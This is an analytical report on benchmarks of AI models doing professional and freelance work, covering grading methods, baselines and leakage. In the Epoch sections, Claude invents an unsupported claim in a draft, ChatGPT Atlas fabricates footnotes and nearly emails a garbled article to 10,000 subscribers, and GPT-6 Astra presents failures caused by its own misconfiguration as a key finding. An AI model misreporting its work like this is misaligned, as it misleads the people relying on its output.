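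The models also get only one attempt at each task, though an attempt can involve many steps. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took an average of 24 turns on each GDPval task, while Claude Fable 5.1 took 60. But nobody comments on a draft, so OpenAI acknowledges that GDPval misses work such as revising a legal brief after a client's feedback. The single attempt could also make models look worse than they are. A manager who received a report without the requested spreadsheet could simply ask for it, and Patwardhan and colleagues expect win rates to rise when professionals adjust their requests after a poor attempt.

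A related complaint is that jobs consist of more than tasks like these. OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, replied in an interview that BusinessGhana republished as *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* that people can hand some of their work to a model and "do potentially higher value things". He largely accepts the point, since he describes AI as taking over parts of a job. In the later version of their paper, Patwardhan and colleagues add that the results are "not intended to inform or justify personnel decisions" such as hiring and firing.

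Finally, the 220 tasks have been public since September 2025. This could not have helped the models in the first comparison, which OpenAI tested before publishing the tasks. Newer models may have seen the requests and files in training, and GDPval-AA has the same weakness. OpenAI did not publish the professionals' deliverables with the tasks, which makes it harder for a model to memorise a good answer but doesn't prevent training on similar work. OpenAI also has 1,100 unreleased tasks, and could look for leakage by comparing models' scores on the two sets.

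## Would a paying client accept AI's freelance work?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI mostly on jobs that freelancers had already done for clients. Its main measure, the automation rate, is the share of projects where graders judge the AI's deliverable at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best automation rate was 2.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 1.7%, although a month earlier it had won or tied 38.8% of its comparisons with professionals on another test, GDPval. By November 2026 the best automation rate was 41.3%, so a client would probably still reject most of the best model's work, but far less of it than a year earlier.

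### Where the projects came from

Mazeika and colleagues hired 358 freelancers with verified accounts on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. The freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours through the site, and sold the team samples of past jobs for about $41 each. The team kept fewer than half of the 550 samples and added a few dozen projects from other sources, mostly digital work it found online and had permission to use. The final set has 240 projects.

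Each project consists of a written brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The professionals also reported how long the work took and what they earned. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large. In total, the projects cost about $144,000.

Most of the briefs are for visual, audio or interactive work. The largest categories include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture. One brief is for a browser game in which players merge falling objects, and another is for an interactive map of the World Happiness Report.

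The team left out work that involves physical labour, teamwork or contact with the client. It also left out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that graders could not view in a web browser. Most legal work was unsuitable because it contained personal information. The team also excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. This makes the index better at measuring progress, but it means every model scores lower than it would on a random sample of freelance jobs.

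To guard against contamination, the team published only 10 projects and kept 230 private. None of the briefs turn up in a web search, and the team blocks agents from websites that show some of the finished work. Mazeika and colleagues describe the private projects as the test set, but the published rates match whole numbers of projects out of 240, not 230, so the scores seem to include the public projects. Memorising all 10 could add only about 4 percentage points to a model's score.

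It is harder to rule out that a model was trained on similar work. A developer could buy 10,000 past jobs at $41 each for $410,000, plus the cost of cleaning them up.

### How graders decide

Graders look at the brief, the input files, and the AI's and freelancer's deliverables, then rate the AI's work from 1 to 3 as a reasonable client would. A 1 means the AI's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's, or is so much worse that the client would not accept it. A 2 means it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's and the client would accept it. A 3 means it is also better overall. The automation rate is the share of projects where a majority of three graders give the AI's work a 2 or 3. The team first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards.

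Unlike GDPval's graders, these graders know which deliverable is the human one. Their training also covers common faults in AI work, such as unreadable text in images, which may make them stricter with the AI. However, they have to excuse the AI's minor faults if the freelancer's work has similar ones.

Graders agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because almost all the work was bad enough to fail. Two graders who each passed a random 3% of deliverables would agree

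0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.942

or 94.2% of the time. Graders also compared AI deliverables with each other, choosing the better one or calling a tie. There they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices.

The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every deliverable that the graders had passed. Two of them also reviewed 50 randomly chosen comparisons and found no case where the graders had rejected acceptable work. But with a sample this small, the true rate of such mistakes could be as high as 5.8%, higher than the best agent's score at the time.

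Re-examining every success was easy when the best agent had six, but the best model now has about 99. Graders averaged only 11.4 minutes per evaluation because many deliverables had obvious faults, and they stopped as soon as they found a critical one. Better work takes longer to inspect, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as deliverables become more complex. Hurried graders are more likely to miss a hidden fault than to report one that doesn't exist, so grading mistakes may inflate scores more now than in 2025.

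The index also has no independent human baseline. The team kept only projects where the freelancer's work was good enough for a client, so the human score is 100% by construction. A second freelancer who received the same brief, with no chance to ask questions, would sometimes produce work that the graders rejected. Mazeika and colleagues did not measure how often, so 41.3% could be closer to an ordinary freelancer's score than it looks.

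### The engagement ring

In one brief, a client asked for a new version of their engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone, which is long and pointed at both ends, instead of the existing emerald cut, which is roughly rectangular. The freelancer received a photo and a table of specifications, and had to deliver a 3D model and photorealistic images of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale AI, published three models' attempts. It judged the ring by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to be much better than earlier AI work, but still unprofessional on closer examination. The prongs holding the stone had a low-effort, rounded design, whereas jewellers usually fit V-shaped prongs over a marquise's points, which chip easily. A client who looked only at the pictures might have been satisfied, but a jeweller working from the 3D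 model would probably have had to redesign the setting.

The typical failures of 2025 were much cruder. In about 400 evaluations, Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%, and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%. One deliverable could have several of these faults. Some videos lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one view to the next.

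The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and simple code. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment and designed Halloween adverts for a food company. The successful projects tended to be ones that paid less. Manus, the best agent in 2025, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720 of the $143,991 on offer, or 1.2%.

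### How the best score rose

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Successes out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages. The Center for AI Safety first posted 16.1% for Fable 5, the figure Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* on July 6. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology publication, explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, of which Fable 5 had succeeded on 35. If it had failed all 22 remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The later figure of 15.8% implies that it succeeded on three of them.

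### Better models or a better set-up?

The researchers changed the test conditions between October 2025 and July 2026. In 2025 an attempt cost $2.34 on average, and the agents that controlled a desktop had a default limit of one hour. In July 2026 each model had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when it needed one, and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications for 3D modelling, video, music and other work. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5.

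The July set-up also added a second agent as a critic, because agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic opened the files, took screenshots and compared the result with the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revised its work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety reports that this loop improves results, but doesn't say by how much.

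No older model was tested with the new set-up, so the set-up's effect is hard to separate from that of better models. But GPT-5.5 had all these advantages except the larger budget and scored 6.3%, while Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%. The set-up alone therefore probably accounts for at most a few percentage points of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. It may have helped Fable 5 more than the others, because a critic is only useful if the model can identify faults and fix them.

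Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, with the same desktop tools and time limit. Fable 5 got three times the budget because it cost more per token, the unit of text developers charge for. The researchers set both budgets high enough for most projects to finish. Most of Fable 5's 7.5-point lead therefore probably came from the model rather than the setup or budget.

With the larger budgets, AI compares less favourably with freelancers on cost than it seemed to in 2025, when an attempt cost $2.34. If every attempt by Fable 5 had cost the full $150, each accepted project would have cost about $950 (150 / 0.158), while the freelancers' average price was $633. The actual cost was lower because most attempts stayed under the limit, but the client would also have to spend time finding the acceptable deliverables.

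### Who graded the November result?

The 41.3% figure comes from a table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page for the model. The page doesn't say who graded the work or which scaffold and budget the agents had, and refers readers to the model's system card for the methods. Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, runs the human grading for the index and offers to evaluate models on request, so it may have graded this work.

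The other scores in the table support that guess. Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%, a little more than the 15.8% that human graders gave Fable 5 in July. It would probably have scored much higher if the November scores had come from an automated judge as lenient as the one the Center for AI Safety tried.

Fable 5.1's score also makes it unlikely that a more generous set-up raised every model's score. If Anthropic tested both versions under the same conditions, the 23-point gain from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 came from the model. If Fable 5.2 had a different budget or a better scaffold, that could account for part of the gain. The reasoning setting probably doesn't, since Fable 5.2 ran at high effort and the other models ran at the highest effort available to them. Fable 5.2 is also a fifth cheaper per token than Fable 5.1, so it could do more work on the same budget.

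The 95% margin of error on the new score is

1.96 × √(0.413 × 0.587 / 240) ≈ 0.062

or about 6 points, which puts the true rate between 35% and 48%. This covers only chance in the selection of projects, not mistakes by graders. Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, a difference of one project. Fable 5.2's lead over them is much too large to be chance.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks this gain is enough to show that the model can do important tasks that AI could not do before. The results largely support him, because Fable 5.2 must have completed at least 48 projects that Opus 5.5 failed, though Opus 5.5 might have completed some of those with more attempts.

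### Longer projects were not harder

On GDPval, models did worse on tasks that took professionals longer. The Center for AI Safety didn't find this pattern in the July results, where the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as human completion time rose. METR's time horizons, which assume that longer tasks are harder, therefore fit this kind of work poorly.

The Center says this is because freelance projects differ in too many ways besides length. A skilled musician can transcribe a piece of music fairly quickly, but current models can't do it reliably. Digital art or a program might take a person many hours and a model a few minutes. A client therefore can't assume AI will do well on a job just because it is short.

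The evidence for this is limited. The freelancers reported their own completion times, and 16% of projects have no reported time. GPT-5.5 succeeded on only 15 projects and Opus 4.8 on 20, so if the projects were divided into four equal groups by length, each model would average about four or five successes per group. A moderate decline in success on longer projects could easily go unnoticed. Longer projects might also be harder within a single field, such as animation, even if that pattern disappears when all fields are combined.

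### What about other professions?

Mazeika and colleagues describe the index as highly representative of remote knowledge work. They found that its projects take about as long as the jobs in a sample of 275 from Upwork. But they compared the types of work by sorting Upwork's list of categories, without weighting each category by its number of jobs. They acknowledge that the actual jobs include more software work. An index that counts every category equally gives a lot of weight to design and media, where models have been weak.

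A low score on the index is therefore poor evidence that AI can't write a contract or a financial report. Architecture and game projects often require an agent to inspect a 3D scene or play the game to find its own mistakes, and many failures in 2025 happened because agents couldn't do this. An accountant rarely needs these skills. This difference in work probably explains much of the large gap between GPT-5's scores on GDPval and this index, though clients' standards and the exclusion of writing also matter.

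The recent gains may not carry over to other professions either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among Fable 5.2's improvements, and the model scored 73.4% on a chart-reading test, compared with 44.8% for Fable 5.1. Better vision would help with rings and floor plans more than with most paperwork. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Anthropic's table shows a much smaller difference between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 is five points ahead in rubric grading and slightly behind in ratings from direct comparisons. A manager in an accounting firm should therefore not expect Fable 5.2 to succeed twice as often as Opus 5.5.

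The index also captures only part of the messiness of real work. Many of its projects require taste, and no program can decide whether the result is good enough. But the team made sure that each brief and its files contained all the information the freelancer needed, and organized every brief under the same three headings. An analyst writing the board paper about the warehouse lease would first have to find that information and decide what to believe.

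As on GDPval, an agent can't show anyone a draft. A real client who hired Fable 5 for the engagement ring could have sent the design back and asked for different prongs.

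## How do models cope when the context is spread over thousands of documents?

Office workers often have to find the facts they need in emails, chat messages and spreadsheets that other people wrote for other purposes. Artificial Analysis launched AA-Briefcase in June 2026 to measure how well models do this. The best model at launch met every grading criterion on only 3% of the tasks.

### Four projects and 25,000 messages

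Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four simulated projects, in data science, product management, banking operations and strategy for heavy industry. Experts from companies such as Google, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group spent months writing them. Each project lasts several weeks, with up to five tasks a week, and the 91 tasks call for deliverables such as financial models, board presentations and design mock-ups. Together, the projects contain nearly 2,000 files, including exports of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. A single task can involve hundreds of files, some of which contradict one another. All four projects are private, and a fifth, public one doesn't count towards the scores.

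Graders first use a rubric to check whether the model followed the instructions, found requirements hidden in the files, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. They then compare its deliverable with another model's, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. Artificial Analysis combines all three results into one rating. Like the GDPval-AA ratings, this rating doesn't measure how close any model is to a professional.

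A model does each task in a project in a separate run and can't see what it submitted for earlier tasks, whereas an employee in the fourth week would remember which spreadsheet had turned out to be wrong in the second.

### Why better models' mistakes are harder to spot

Claude Fable 5 had the highest rubric score at launch, and it met every criterion on about three of the 91 tasks. A deliverable that misses one minor criterion may still be usable, so the share of usable work could be well above 3%. But on 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

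For each criterion, Artificial Analysis worked out the smallest set of files a model would have to read to meet it. Models that met at least 30% of criteria overall met about 55% of the criteria that needed only the prompt and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Weaker models' results fell more steeply.

Scattered information makes strong models fail more often, but it is not the main reason they fail. They missed about 45% of the criteria that required no searching and 60% of those that required at least five files. If the two groups were otherwise equally hard, the need to search would account for only 15 of those 60 percentage points. The real share is probably smaller, because criteria that require five or more files are also likely to require more calculation and more weighing of conflicting evidence.

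When weaker models failed, they most often missed relevant files, submitted something unusable or submitted nothing. When stronger models failed, they more often left requirements unmet, including requirements buried in the files. Wrong or unfinished analysis and formatting errors were common among all the models. These are shares of each group's failures, so strong models don't necessarily miss more requirements than weak ones. Missed requirements may make up a larger share of their failures because they less often overlook files or submit unusable work or nothing.

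This change makes mistakes harder to spot for whoever checks the work. A manager notices within seconds that a spreadsheet is missing or won't open. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* says the stronger models fail "more quietly", because they meet the obvious requirements but miss details that emerge only from several sources. In the invented warehouse lease example, a model might write a polished board paper that uses the £410,000 rent from March. A director could catch the mistake only if they knew about the landlord's April letter.

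Models are also getting better at making their work look finished. The two models with the best presentation scores, Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, viewed images of their own files an average of 21 and 12 times per task, respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so about once every ten tasks. These checks help a model find a broken chart, but they won't reveal a Slack message it never read.

### What would a professional score?

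Artificial Analysis reported no human baseline at launch, so it is unknown whether 3% is far below what professionals would achieve or fairly close to it. The experts who wrote the projects know where the contradictions are, but someone else given the same folder might miss many of them. On CEO Bench, even the experts' reference answers sometimes failed the rubrics.

If the messages are spread evenly, each project has about 6,250 Slack messages and 875 emails. At ten seconds per Slack message and a minute per email, a person would need about 32 hours to read them, before opening any other file. Opus 4.8 took about 24 minutes per task. A professional with only 24 minutes would probably do much worse than the models. An employee who had worked on the project from the start would have read most of the messages as they arrived, and might do much better.

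A fair baseline could test two groups of professionals. One group would receive the whole folder at once, as the models do, and the other would work through the project week by week. Comparing a model with the first group would show whether it can replace a consultant who joins mid-project, and comparing it with the second would show whether it can replace a member of the team.

The launch results also predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2 scores five points higher than Opus 5.5 on the rubrics, but without human scores, readers can't tell how much closer it comes to a professional's performance.

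### Do models notice the real problem?

A model can read every relevant file and still misunderstand what the task is about. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tested this with much shorter documents. Of its 223 tasks, 185 come from real incidents in areas such as acquisitions, contract negotiations, pharmacy and office politics. Most include reference files, which average only 50 to 100 lines, so models can easily read everything. The tasks are difficult because the request suggests the wrong analysis.

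In one task, a sales executive forwards an email celebrating an $85,000 sale to a financial company with 12,000 employees. The file lists six contacts at the customer, all users or technical staff. Nobody from procurement, legal, security or finance appears, which suggests that the customer hasn't started its approval process. A good answer would warn against counting the sale as closed. Maloo rewrote any line in the files that stood out because of its wording or position, so that models couldn't find the problem just by looking for odd sentences.

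A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, checks each response against 15 yes-or-no criteria. Five are mandatory, and a response that fails any of them scores 0. Otherwise the score is

0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i

where g is the share of five "good-to-have" criteria that the response meets, and i is the share of five "ideal" ones.

Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the 16 models, met all the mandatory criteria on 61 of 219 tasks (27.9%), and GPT-5.4 did so on 21.1%. These figures come from each model's best run out of three, so they slightly overstate typical performance. Opus 4.6 averaged 82.6% on the tasks it passed, and still met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria on those it failed. A reader therefore couldn't tell from a response's thoroughness whether it addressed the right problem.

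Maloo writes that the same models can explain the relevant concepts when asked directly, and concludes that they fail to apply what they know. This is plausible, since the concepts are in any economics textbook. But Maloo acknowledges that nobody ran the tasks with hints. Doing so would show whether the models only fail to notice the problem, in which case their scores would rise a lot, or are also bad at solving it.

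### The engineer who had sued before

In the task that Maloo describes most fully, the model plays a manager who has to write the goals for a senior engineer's performance improvement plan. The plan, which human resources has approved, sets out what the engineer must do to keep their job.

The engineer is technically strong but hard to work with. The case file lists six incidents over four months, including public criticism in a Slack channel with 147 members. Three engineers have quit or transferred in the past year, citing this behaviour. The engineer is also the only person who maintains three critical systems, and has written little usable documentation for them. The engineer recently said, "My last company tried to push me out too," and, after losing a previous job, sued for wrongful termination and settled out of court.

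A conventional plan would ask the engineer to communicate professionally and participate constructively in code reviews. According to Maloo's expert reading, the engineer is preparing another lawsuit, and the plan will be evidence in it. The engineer can say that colleagues refused to cooperate if a goal depends on them, or that the manager is biased if the goal is to be more professional.

The mandatory criteria follow from these predictions. Every goal must depend on the engineer alone, and it must be objectively clear whether the engineer met it. Documenting the critical systems must be a primary goal, so that the company no longer depends on one person. The response must also acknowledge the risk of a lawsuit and not use peer reviews. All 16 models failed at least one of these criteria and scored zero. They mostly wrote ordinary improvement plans and treated the earlier lawsuit as background.

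A manager should certainly notice the lawsuit, but some of the other criteria are debatable. Human resources had said that lawyers would review the plan before anyone delivered it, so a manager could reasonably leave part of the legal strategy to them. In the expert reading, the plan is not meant to change the engineer's behaviour, and an employment lawyer might worry about how that would look in court. Goals about documentation also do little to address the behaviour that drove three colleagues away. Yet a response that identified the legal risk and included one goal about code reviews would score zero, the same as a response that identified nothing.

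The 27.9% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Opus 4.6 noticed the real problem. A model that met each of five mandatory criteria 77.5% of the time, independently, would pass

0.775⁵ ≈ 0.28

or 28% of tasks. It could have noticed the problem much more often than that and lost the remaining tasks over details of the remedy. KWBench has no human baseline either. Practitioners checked that the situations were realistic and suitably difficult, but they didn't take the test.

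Maloo's figures by type of task fit the overall totals only if a task counts as passed when any of the eight best models passed it. On that reading, at least one model passed 67% of the financial analysis tasks and 64% of the tasks that require a hard decision, such as abandoning a nearly finished project that no longer has a market, but only 25% of the tasks that involve an adversary, such as a short seller attacking the company. The models thus had less trouble with judgment in general than with other people's hidden motives. Maloo suspects that training models to be helpful makes them take people at their word.

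The models also passed different tasks. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 passed 82 tasks between them, but only 26 were passed by both. The eight best models together passed about half the benchmark, and Maloo proposes sending each task to whichever model suits it. This would require the user to know in advance which model will identify the problem, and a user who knew that might not need a model's help. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since the same model could pass different tasks on another run.

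### Is it under 1% or 59.3%?

AA-Briefcase and KWBench need a grader to interpret the model's work. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *Agents' Last Exam* by having programs check most results. The Berkeley-led benchmark covers 55 fields of mostly digital work. Experts submit projects that took them days or weeks, along with the input files and their own deliverable. The agent has up to five hours on a virtual computer with the necessary professional software. A program then compares the agent's files with a reference the agent can't see.

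At launch in June 2026, the team had 1,490 tasks and published about 150 of them. It sorted the public tasks into three overlapping groups. Near-Term contains tasks that current agents can partly complete, Full-Spectrum has at least one task from every field, and Last-Exam has the 38 hardest. Agents received full marks on Last-Exam tasks less than 1% of the time on average, and none completed more than one. This low rate is less surprising if the team chose those tasks partly because agents had failed them.

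Three months later, OpenAI reported a score of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, without saying which tasks or measure it had used. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, a leaderboard from a data company that helped fund the benchmark, the 59.3% is Astra's average score over all the public tasks, including partial credit. The figure of under 1% counted only full marks on the 38 hardest tasks.

| Public tasks | GPT-5.5, full marks | GPT-6 Astra, full marks | GPT-6 Astra, average score |
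|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (67) | 44.0% | 52.2% | 82.3% |
| Full-Spectrum (55) | 22.4% | 30.9% | 51.8% |
| Last-Exam (38) | 2.6% | 10.5% | 27.4% |
| All | 26.6% | 34.2% | 59.3% |

Astra therefore completed about a third of the tasks. Of the 38 hardest, it completed four, GPT-5.5 had completed one, and Claude Opus 5.5 later completed six. This is progress, but far less than you would expect from a rise from 1% to 59.3%.

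Whether the average score or the share of full marks is more useful depends on the task. Many of the scoring programs apply a pass-or-fail condition before they measure quality. For instructions to a cutting machine, the program first checks whether the tool would collide with anything, and gives a zero if it would, however accurate the rest of the design is. Instructions that avoid collisions but produce a part of slightly the wrong shape can still earn partial credit, though a customer might have to throw the part away.

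The newest results come from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a different set of 122 public tasks, on which GPT-6 Astra received full marks 42.6% of the time. The same model scored 34.2% on the original set, so most of the difference probably comes from the change of tasks. On the new set, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5%, about six more tasks than GPT-6 Astra completed, and Fable 5.2 at 46.9%. With 122 tasks, the margin of error on each score is about 9 points, so neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Fable 5.2 is clearly ahead of the other.

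Leakage could explain some of these gains. The organisers plan to replace the public tasks about every six months and to use private ones for the official leaderboard, but the results above all come from public tasks. Developers can also train on similar tasks. *Sage-A1.5* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, describes a process in which agents develop new tasks from a few dozen handmade ones of the same type, while other agents check the results.

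### What checking by code leaves out

Sun and colleagues reject any task whose result can be checked only by asking a model whether it looks right. One example is designing a role-playing game with monsters, which has no objectively correct result. They would accept reproducing an existing game in a particular program, because code can play both games with the same moves and compare the maps, characters and events. This task still requires technical skill, but no judgment about what would make a game enjoyable.

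Some tasks have more than one right answer. In the talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), Sun and Han explain that many tool paths can cut the same part, so their program accepts any path that avoids collisions and produces the right shape. For numerical work, experts set a range of acceptable answers. Agents can also choose their own methods. On some biology tasks, they skipped the 3D brain viewer that a researcher would use, read the data files directly and still passed.

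A minority of tasks with visual results, such as video clips and rendered scenes, need a language model as a judge. The model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about the evidence and code adds up the answers, so a dull-looking scene could still get full marks.

The remaining tasks are still hard and require professional knowledge. Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of one agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7, and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents that lacked specialised knowledge often improvised a script instead of using the software a professional would have chosen. Clear tasks with checkable answers can therefore still show when an agent doesn't know the field.

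But the review process removes much of what makes office work messy. Before a task enters the benchmark, its expert must specify the request, the input files, the software, the deliverable and the evaluation method. Other experts then confirm that the agent will have enough context. The agent therefore doesn't have to work out what a client meant by a vague request like "something on the Northfield lease", or notice that an essential letter is missing.

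Sun and colleagues treat passing these tasks as evidence that an agent is ready for sustained work in the profession. That goes too far for jobs where much of the work is deciding what to produce. To include the board paper, they would have to narrow it to a task such as finding the current rent and floor area and calculating the cost of renewing or moving. A program could check those figures, and perhaps the two-page limit. But an agent could get full marks and still recommend a five-year lease on a building the company may not need in two years.

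## Can models do one organisation's daily work to its own standard?

An employer can test whether AI can do its work by giving a model some ordinary assignments and having its own staff decide whether the results are good enough. It doesn't have to turn the work into tasks a program can check. Epoch AI ran this kind of test three times in 2026. In the latest round, in November, it tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

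### Anson Ho's three tasks

Epoch AI's Anson Ho ran the first test in February, using three pieces of work that people at the institute had already done. Ho chose tasks that matter in the job and seemed fairly hard for AI, then spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get the agents available then to complete it. An attempt counted as a success only if Ho would have used the result, and none succeeded.

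One task was to rebuild the interactive web page for GATE, Epoch's economic model of automation, which has more than 40 adjustable parameters. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, received the paper, the original page, descriptions of the graphs and the range of each parameter. Its page looked good and ran, but many of its predictions were far from GATE's, which someone who checked only that the page worked would have missed. In its version, the world economy grew by 5% to 6% a year with little automation, by 3% with more, and by 5% to 6% again once automation was nearly complete. Ho points out that even economists who doubt AI will cause explosive growth should find this odd.

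Ho also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article that Ho had already published, about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. Claude had the survey questions, the outcomes and all the results, along with recent Epoch articles as examples of style. Its first draft had no graphs or links to sources and left out some of the questions. Claude also wrote that forecasters had underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test because such tests had received less public attention than others, but Ho could find no justification for this. Ho then gave it about 40 comments over two rounds. Claude added the graphs and links, but so many small errors remained that Ho would rather have rewritten the article from scratch.

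The remaining task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. The work is mostly tedious and takes Ho about two hours. Claude, working through a browser extension, could not copy the whole text at once, and on a second try it began reading the document one screenshot at a time. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than 10,000 subscribers.

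Ho forecast when an AI would succeed at each task on its first try:

| Task | Chance by the end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the GATE web page | 10% | Late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish the article | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho finds writing the article much easier than building the web page, but expects AI to take about a year longer to master the article. AI companies can earn more from programming than from writing, and can measure progress in it more easily. Ho could extrapolate from METR's time horizons for the web page, but the forecast for the article is closer to a guess.

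Ho argues that researchers should accept some loss of rigour in exchange for tasks closer to real work, because GPT-5.2 had matched experts on GDPval without much visible effect on the economy. That argument is reasonable, but the results of such an informal test depended on one person's taste and skill with AI. Ho acknowledges that some people could have got more out of the same agents, which are now several versions old.

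### The October study

Hong and colleagues expanded Ho's trial into the Epoch Automation Reports, which test AI on the institute's regular work. In the first study, published in October, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and roughly the context a new hire would have. Mantell and Stewart add that each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

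According to *Kelly Hong*, Epoch AI's profile of the lead researcher, Epoch graded the work by hand. Its rubrics list the criteria it would use to judge an employee's work on the same task, so a score of 100% means Epoch would be content to let the model do the task. This makes the top of the scale easier to interpret than on CEO Bench, where nobody knows what score a competent professional would get. Scores below 100% are harder to interpret, because a model that meets 65% of the criteria has not necessarily done 65% of the job.

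Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected the work or asked for revisions if a person had submitted it. The leading models did best at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They did worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgment. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trouble even with the well-defined tasks.

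### A misread experiment and a crowded chart

GPT-6 Astra made the most revealing mistake while running a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token budget, the limit on how much text a model may produce, too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities.

Such a mistake can badly distort a comparison. Suppose a model gives the right answer 70% of the time when it has room to finish. If 22% of its runs are cut off at random, its measured score falls to

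0.78 × 70% ≈ 55%

The limit would probably hurt some models more than others, because models that reason at length reach it more often. A better model could then rank below a worse one. An inexperienced researcher might also set the budget too low, but a careful one would wonder why more than a fifth of the runs were blank, look at a few of them and run the experiment again.

A grader using a rubric could easily miss this kind of error. Astra ran the experiment and reported a striking result, so a grader who checked only for those things would have passed the work. Catching the mistake takes someone who knows how such experiments go wrong. Epoch has many people who do, which is an advantage of having an employer grade its own kind of work.

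Fable 5.1 had a different problem when it made a graphic. It received many examples of Epoch's style, but its graph contained too much information to communicate effectively. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. The examples presumably show how much Epoch leaves out of its charts, but a model has to notice this for itself, just as the analyst in the warehouse example had to notice that the chair never reads past the second page.

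Fable 5.1 can usually make a basic chart to Epoch's standard on its first attempt, so Hong and colleagues removed that task from the study. Epoch's staff now leave part of this routine work to AI. But the model can't yet be trusted to decide what a more ambitious graphic should show.

Removing the task also made the models look slightly worse. If Fable 5.1 had scored 100% on it and 65% on average across the other 11, its overall average would have been about 68%. The number of tasks a model can take over matters more, and it would have been one in 12 instead of none in 11. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models master, later averages could stay low while AI takes over more of the institute's work. A running count of the removed tasks would show this progress better than the average.

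### The November follow-up

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that it scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169, and Fable 5.1 had scored 166. About a week later, Hong published the new results on Epoch's tasks. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index by then, but they too fell short of the employee standard.

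This result is compatible with a lot of progress. A model could go from meeting 65% of the criteria to meeting 90% and still fail if the missing 10% included something like Astra's misread experiment. Fable 5.2 more than doubled Fable 5.1's automation rate on the Remote Labor Index, but a model can complete many more freelance projects than its predecessor and still not be reliable enough for Epoch to let it work on a research report unsupervised.

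The index and the work tasks also gave different results in October. Epoch's updated statistical method gives a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, yet the two were roughly tied on Epoch's own work. Either the skills that separate the two models on benchmarks matter less in this work, or 11 tasks are too few to show the difference.

### Would an employee score 100%?

Epoch says it holds the models to the same standards as its staff, but its staff may not always meet those standards on a first attempt. Ho usually gets many helpful comments from colleagues on a draft, so he gave Claude two rounds of comments. The models in the October study got none. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised the models' work, but people's work gets revised too.

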